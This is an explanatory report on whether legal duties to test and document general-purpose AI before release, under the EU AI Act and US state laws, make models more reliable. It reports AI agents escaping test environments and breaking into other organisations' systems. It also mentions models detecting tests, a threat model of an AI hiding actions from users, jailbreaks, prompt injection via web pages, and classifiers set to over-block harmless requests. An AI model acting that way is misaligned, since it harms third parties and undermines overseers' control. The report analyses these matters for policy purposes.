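# Does mandated pre-deployment testing and documentation improve the reliability of general-purpose AI?

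## What is being required, and what would count as better reliability?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws in the European Union and California now require the companies that make the most capable models to look for serious risks before release and to document what they found and did. Lawmakers hope that this will catch harms early. People often confuse this with a second hope, that models tested this way will also be more dependable in everyday use.

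### Who makes the models, and who builds on them

A model's developer is the company that trains and releases it (the "provider" in EU law). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers first train a base model on a very large body of data, which takes weeks or months. They then refine it, alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specifications. Testing is therefore already part of development, but a law can change which tests developers run, how thorough those tests are and who sees the results.

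People rarely use a model such as GPT-5 on its own. They usually use a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A downstream developer is a company that builds a product on someone else's model, such as an airline that puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the EU AI Act's definition for German companies: a general-purpose model shows "significant generality" and can go into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This makes testing awkward, because the model's developer tests it without knowing most of the products it will end up in, while the airline knows its own product but did not train the model.

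The heaviest legal duties fall on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computing used in training. EU law ties those duties to "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights.

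### What "before deployment" means

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to users outside the company. But deployment often happens in stages. A developer can use a new model internally, then give it to selected customers, then release it to the public, and keep changing it after that.

Internal use is the hardest stage to classify. *Recital 97* of the AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are an exception, unless the model has systemic risk. Even so, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says it remains an open question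 whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" lets working internal systems escape the duties altogether. This matters outside the company because companies use their best internal models to build the next public ones.

Updates raise the opposite problem. In the Act, as SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, "placing on the market" means *first* making a model available in the EU, but developers keep fine-tuning their models after that date and connect them to new tools and databases. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life and require the developer to keep the documents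 current throughout. But a test result describes only the version tested, so unless someone repeats the test, it is weak evidence about the version customers are using six months later.

### The 2023 draft

The idea of testing these models for dependability as well as danger goes back to June 2023, when the European Parliament voted to amend the draft AI Act. One amendment, Article 28b, would have required providers of "foundation models" (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models) to design them to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Corrigibility is, loosely, how far people can correct a model or stop it. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* lists only performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity,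 arguably the four easiest to test.

The draft also set out the methods: evaluation (any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) involving independent experts, documented analysis, and "extensive testing" from the first concept onwards. Providers would have had to document the risks they could not remove and give downstream developers intelligible instructions. These requirements would have applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones. The draft did not specify how much predictability is "appropriate" or how to measure it.

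The vote only set the European Parliament's position for negotiations with the other EU institutions, as the National Law Review explained in *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). The final Act dropped the obligation for general-purpose models to reach an appropriate level of performance or predictability. It generally requires developers of these models to provide documentation and have a copyright policy, and only those whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate them and manage their risks. The chapters of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* follow the same division.

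### The parts of reliability

The part dropped from the text is close to what most users would mean by a reliable model. The *International AI Safety Report* defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, which is sensible but too broad to measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry handle reliability, and split it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure each separately from accuracy. By "safety" they mean only that failures at legitimate tasks do limited damage, and they exclude deliberate attacks.

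To judge a law, we have to put correctness and security back into the definition of reliability. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but useless, and cybersecurity was on the Parliament's list from the start. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, but six parts are enough here, and the airline's chatbot can fail at each of them.

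| Part of reliability | The question | How the chatbot might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the answer right? | It cites a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that the airline does not offer |
| Consistency | Does the same request get the same result each time? | It grants a refund on Monday and denies an identical claim on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Does the result survive a change of wording or a technical hitch? | It handles "cancel my booking" but not "I won't be flying after all" |
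| Predictability of failure | Can anyone tell which answers are likely to be wrong? | Its stated confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so staff cannot tell which to check |
| Harmful behaviour | Does it do damage in the course of an ordinary task? | It changes a booking without checking who is asking |
| Security | Can an attacker turn it against its users? | Instructions hidden in a web page make it give out another passenger's details |

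The bereavement fare is a real case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among documented failures.

An average score doesn't show whether a system's failures are predictable. Suppose an airline tests two chatbots, and each gets 80 per cent of requests right. The first fails only on requests involving a group booking, so the airline can send those to a person. The second is equally likely to fail on any kind of request, so the airline has to check every answer.

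A model can also get better on one part and worse on another. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats. Accuracy climbed, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the general-assistant tasks.

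The components of that total did not all improve. Recent models broke the customer-service rules less often, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on the general-assistant tasks, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their own successes from their failures. Both results are possible because a model that succeeds at 70 tasks in 100 and reports 70 per cent confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't help the user find the 30 failures. Larger models were also often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task and do not always use the same one.

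These results come from two sets of tasks, with a language model judging the rule violations, and developers have released newer models since, so the exact pattern may well change. But anyone who claims that a law "improved reliability" has to specify which part of reliability, and the duties now in force mainly address the extreme end of harm and security. The same is largely true of developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s comparison, most frameworks concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere's is unusual in also covering harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code. A developer could fully comply with most of the others and still release a model that makes inconsistent decisions about the same refund request.

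### From a legal duty to fewer failures

For a duty to test to make models more dependable, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Because of the duty, the developer runs a test that it would not otherwise have run.
2. The test finds a fault.
3. The developer fixes the fault or holds back the release.
4. Fewer failures follow in actual use.

It is hard to establish whether the duty adds any tests, because developers were already testing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. A long list of tests in a system card (the public report released with a model) is therefore no evidence that the law had any effect. Better evidence would be tests that appear only once a duty takes effect, especially at developers that had never run them.

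To learn whether tests find faults, researchers can plant known faults and count how many the testers catch. They can also check whether earlier tests had looked for the failures that surfaced after release. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk after release. It also notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

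Records of changes made between testing and launch, such as a delay, retraining, or a new safeguard (a measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm, such as a filter), would be evidence that developers act on what they find. Some of this evidence exists. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Test results can evidently change a release, but the companies' own frameworks already called for such precautions, so this episode is not evidence of what a legal duty would add.

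To measure failures in use, researchers need the number of failures per task or per user, with some allowance for severity, and before-and-after figures for the same kind of use. A count of incidents is not enough because it also depends on how much people use general-purpose AI, which had almost a billion users by early 2026. If use doubles while the failure rate falls by a third, the number of incidents still goes up.

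A weakness at any step in the chain limits the overall effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the duty leads to new tests for half of all serious faults, those tests catch 40 per cent of the faults they look for, developers fix 80 per cent of the faults caught, and 70 per cent of the fixes hold up in use. The duty then prevents only about 11 per cent of serious faults from causing failures (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7), even though none of the individual rates is below 40 per cent.

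The chain leaves some things out. Developers who know a test is coming may build more carefully, so the duty can work even if the test finds nothing. Documents can also help, if the airline reads that a model is poor at arithmetic and doesn't use it for refunds. And a duty can backfire, for instance by taking engineers' time away from fixing everyday faults.

### Why nobody has measured the whole effect

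The rules are very new. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 but became enforceable only a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices after recent incidents. The *International AI Safety Report* had concluded in February that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect risk management or actual outcomes.

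The heavier duties also apply to few developers, which the European Commission describes as a "small number of providers". Its voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, has 21 full signatories, many of which do not make frontier models. With so few companies, one developer's change of policy could obscure any effect of the law.

The deeper difficulty is the lack of a good comparison group. AI developers are not randomly assigned to be covered by a law, as patients in a trial are assigned to get a drug. The large developers sell much the same models around the world, so users in a country with no such law may still benefit from tests the EU required. Models too small to fall under the heavier duties are not a suitable comparison group either, because they differ from frontier models in the capabilities that trigger those duties. Comparing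 models just above and just below the legal threshold would be fairer, but there are few such models, and a company that makes both kinds may well test them the same way.

The remaining option is to compare models from before the law with models from after it, but other things changed too. Rabanser and colleagues found that rule-breaking fell across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the EU's duties began in the middle of that period. A naive before-and-after comparison would make the law look responsible. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained models to break fewer rules, which they might have done just because customers dislike wrong refunds. Models that reason at length before answering were also generally more reliable than those that do not, and developers did not adopt that technique to satisfy a regulator.

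Even the data for a better study comes largely from the companies being studied. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

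## What do the laws require before a model is released?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models. Laws in the US states of California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish their own rules for testing and follow them, which lets developers decide how demanding those rules are. None of these laws makes a developer submit its test results and wait for an official to approve the release.

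### What every developer must document in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market, and mostly requires paperwork. The developer must write technical documentation, keep it current and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". They include the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it.

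Article 53 requires developers to document their evaluation results but doesn't specify which evaluations to run. A developer that ran three tests and recorded the results honestly would probably comply.

A second document goes to downstream developers and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. For the airline with the chatbot, this may be the most useful requirement in the Act, but a lot depends on how precise the document is. A warning that the model "may make errors in calculations" and a table of error rates for each kind of calculation both describe a limitation, but only the table would help the airline decide whether to let the chatbot work out refunds.

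Every developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires developers to publish. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two documents unless they carry systemic risk.

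### The extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. One chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

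The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can revise the criteria as the technology changes, and it can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this power to designate with the fixed thresholds common in US bills.

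The EU AI Act's *Article 55* then adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and run and document adversarial tests, also called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
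- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- give the model and the physical infrastructure behind it adequate protection against cyberattack.

These duties require developers to test their models, not just publish a policy, but their purpose is narrow. The Act ties the adversarial tests to systemic risks. The European Commission's examples include cyberattacks, disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. Even the cybersecurity duty mainly protects the model itself from theft or tampering, and does little for an airline passenger whose details leak because somebody hid instructions for the model in a web page.

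For these models, the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* (2024) also requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the developer must describe its red teaming.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act names no particular test and sets no pass mark. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. Most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta did not, according to Euronews. Developers that refuse to sign still have the same duties. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

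A company that signs the chapter must first write a safety framework in which it states what level of each risk it will accept. Before release, it must apply those criteria to the model, and if the risks are unacceptable, it must restrict the model, add safeguards or hold it back. These criteria, which the company sets itself, are the closest thing to a pass mark in the EU's rules.

The company then writes a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. It also explains why the company judged the remaining risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim report on time. The AI Office may therefore not receive the full report until the public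 has been using the model for three weeks. The company must update the report if its reasoning no longer holds. The public sees only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, alongside the company's own staff. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

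The scope of that second exception depends on which evaluators count as qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, but also that the AI Office's views may change. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation, as CSIS points out, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough.

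### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that lists these powers, says the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

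The European Commission's first formal requests, sent on 24 August, covered developers' safety practices as well as their documentation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers of the most advanced models received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says that developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55.

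A developer that ignores a request gets a second one, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring that too.

OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after their AI agents got out of test environments in the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

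Unnamed people told Bloomberg that formal investigations may follow in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Four months of enforcement have produced questions and replies, but no public finding that any developer tested too little.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

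The two companies may have a defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing or development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say that the Act therefore does not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all.

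The exemption can be reconciled with the requirement to test before release if the testing duty takes effect at release, when the developer must have adequate evaluations to show for its model. On this reading, the Act regulates whether the tests exist and how good they are, but does little to regulate whether the developer ran them safely.

One argument for a wider reading is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, which would be strange if development were entirely out of scope. The people quoted in Stanciuc's account read it this way and suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 binds "providers", and a company becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are certainly providers of the models they already sell, but it is less clear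 whether this makes them answerable for an unreleased one.

Another argument depends on what "put into service" means. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before *any* deployment, internal or external. On this reading, a company that uses a new model for its own research loses the exemption, even if no customer ever sees the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act, and notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the OpenAI incident. The European Commission's guidance gives this reading some support, since its exception for purely internal processes doesn't extend to models with systemic risk.

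Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt from the Act. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into a live company's servers is operating in real-world conditions, but it does not fit well within the Act's definition of such testing, which is a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which discusses the exemption in hospitals, describes the boundary between laboratory research and real-world deployment as blurred and asks for clearer guidance.

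The wider reading seems stronger for a model that staff already use in their daily work than for one that has only been run in a test environment. A formal case against either company would be the first real test of which reading applies. The answer matters because developers can use a model internally for months before release, and under the narrow reading the AI Office might learn nothing about that period until the model reaches the market.

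### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are very similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them clause by clause. Each applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

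A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. If a developer trains an equally capable model with a fifth of the computing power, that model can fall below the states' threshold while staying above the EU's.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards before deployment, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

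Developers must do some testing, because they have to publish the results of their assessments. But they choose the tests, the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. A company may well comply by promising two easy tests and running both, but it breaks the law if it promises ten demanding tests and runs only nine. In principle, this gives developers a reason to promise less.

The risks these laws cover are also more extreme than those covered by the EU's rules. According to Latham & Watkins, a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of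 its developer or user. These laws would not cover a model that wrongly refused $2 billion of refunds over thousands of ordinary conversations.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the highest state penalty.

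Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, goes further in requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year from 1 January 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can limit note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the premises.

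The auditor checks whether the company followed the rules, which is different from testing the model. Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act in general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which quotes the statute on this point, describes it as covering only the section on safety frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor mainly compares what a company promised with what it did. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

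The two firms also disagree about dates. Latham & Watkins says Illinois's framework and audit requirements both start in 2028, while DLA Piper says everything except the audits takes effect on 1 January 2027. The difference hardly matters for a developer that already has a framework for California.

According to CSIS, the first version of New York's bill required third-party evaluation, as did California's for a time, but legislators removed the requirement from both. The states also dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"), which had been in an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The enacted requirements are close to what large developers were already doing voluntarily.

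### The federal position in the United States

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The administration's attitude shifted somewhat in April 2026, after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

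The order that followed in June was milder. CSIS describes it as a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before deployment. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. CAISI assesses capabilities and their implications for national security, so a good result is little evidence that a chatbot will quote fares correctly.

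The federal government has still restricted access to frontier models. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. This was a stronger intervention than anything the new state laws provide for, and it did not depend on a legal requirement to test models.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft from one Democrat and one Republican, would have the federal government license private verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). At the maximum rate, a single violation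 would exceed Illinois's $3 million limit on the thirteenth day.

Neither proposal is law, and any bill that this Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so sponsors may find more support next year. A federal law could also override the state laws, as the administration wants. If it did not, developers could still comply with Illinois's law by following federal rules that the state has recognised as substantially equivalent.

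### Other countries

Most governments have no frontier AI developer under their jurisdiction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions outside the United States and China, as of the end of July 2026. It covers provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas.

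Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the sample were in binding law. The rest were in strategies, guidance and other instruments that companies can ignore. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Many governments have set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none can act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample.

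South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems whose training exceeded a set amount of computation. The duty applies to systems, and the Act does not prescribe how anyone should evaluate the underlying model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

Users in all these countries may still benefit from EU rules, and Schwab and colleagues present arguments for and against this. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers and the minimum to everyone else. The opposing view is that the code of practice affects the model itself, and keeping a less safe version for other markets would cost more than it saves. Both could be right about different duties. An airline in Nairobi that uses the model would get any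 safeguards trained into it, but would get a document about the model's limitations only if the developer decided to send it.

### The rules side by side

In the table, a duty to test means that the law itself requires an evaluation. The entries also identify laws that only require developers to follow their own frameworks.

| Rules | Who must test? | Who checks? | Can anyone stop a release? | What must the developer publish? | Maximum penalty |
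|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | No specific test; developers document the tests they run | AI Office, on request | No advance approval; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall in serious cases | Summary of training content | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer; signatories of the code also need outside evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office, which can evaluate the model itself | As above | As above; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary | As above |
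| California SB 53 (from January 2026) | Large developers, as their own frameworks provide | State officials; no compulsory audit | No | Framework and transparency report | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | State officials; no compulsory audit | No | Framework and transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | As in California | State officials and a yearly independent auditor | Not on safety grounds, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before deploying | Framework, transparency report, audit summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
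| US federal framework (June 2026) | Nobody; companies can volunteer | CAISI, where a company has agreed | Not under the framework; the government has used export controls to limit access | Nothing | None |

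## How is a model tested before release, and what is written down?

The laws mostly let developers choose their own tests, so what a duty to test means in practice depends on the developer. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra filters for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has some of those filters relaxed and is for people and organisations the company has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions runs to more than 200 pages and covers each step from the list of risks to the decision to release.

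Anthropic tested the model against its own safety framework and against a separate framework it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The two frameworks share their main thresholds, so it is hard to tell which tests exist because of the law.

### From a list of risks to a threshold

A developer writes a threat model for each risk on its list, describing who or what could cause the harm and what the AI would have to contribute. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, someone with an undergraduate science degree makes a known weapon with the model's help. In the second, a well-funded team develops a new weapon, using the model in place of world-leading specialists.

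Another threat model describes an AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that acts against their wishes while hiding what it does. A further one describes an AI that speeds up research so much that it upsets international security. There are separate tests for cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

The developer then sets a threshold for each threat model. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. As evidence of such a speedup, the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. The weapons thresholds are harder to quantify because they depend on whether a model can "significantly help" a novice or "functionally substitute" for a specialist.

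### Choosing the tests

Some of the tests rely on human judgment. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The chemists' disagreement shows that the result depends on who is on the panel.

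In another exercise, five teams, each with a PhD biologist and a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists were experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and one of the non-expert teams beat an expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

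The automated tests produce scores, which Anthropic compares with marks that it set for "notable" ability.

| Automated test | Mark for notable ability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus (two long tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past the screening of companies that make it to order | All 5 criteria for all 10 viruses and other pathogens | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
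| Predicting and designing RNA sequences from unfamiliar data | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above the mark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | The score of a specialised protein model used alone | Above the mark |

The scores look more precise than they are. Anthropic recently updated the virology question test. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56; on the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The company reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but by the same reasoning, a score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80 probably isn't a meaningful pass. Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

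The marks also don't determine whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mythos 5.1 beat most of them, and Anthropic still concluded that it fell short of the threshold for new weapons. The company describes the RNA and virus-shell tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, objected to the same practice when Anthropic released the model's successor in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agreed with the company's decision on biology but asked what higher score would have changed it.

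### Getting the model to do its best

A test of dangerous abilities can easily understate them, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. For the expert panels and the known-weapons tests, Anthropic mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, and it differs somewhat from the model the company released.

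Test results also depend on how much time and computing power the model gets. In the RNA test, the human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and a million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), and it made eight attempts. One attempt beat the best human at prediction. In a second version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and its scores improved on every measure. The two-hour result was therefore not the best the model could do, and the 24-hour result may not be either, since a well-funded weapons team could spend months. For the virus-shell test, the company ran eight attempts in each of five set-ups, with up to 24 hours for each attempt.

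Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of such models.

Testers who want to know how a model usually behaves need different settings. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. Such tests are a sensible way to estimate how often a chatbot mishandles an ordinary conversation, but they are weaker evidence of how the model behaves when a user gives it an hour to think.

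### Testing the safeguards

Fable 5.1's main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block dangerous requests. Testers try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat safeguards. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, the company set the classifiers to block more requests than it thought strictly necessary, including some harmless ones.

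Without added safety instructions, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. An airline that builds a chatbot on the model writes its own instructions, so it can't assume its chatbot will do as well.

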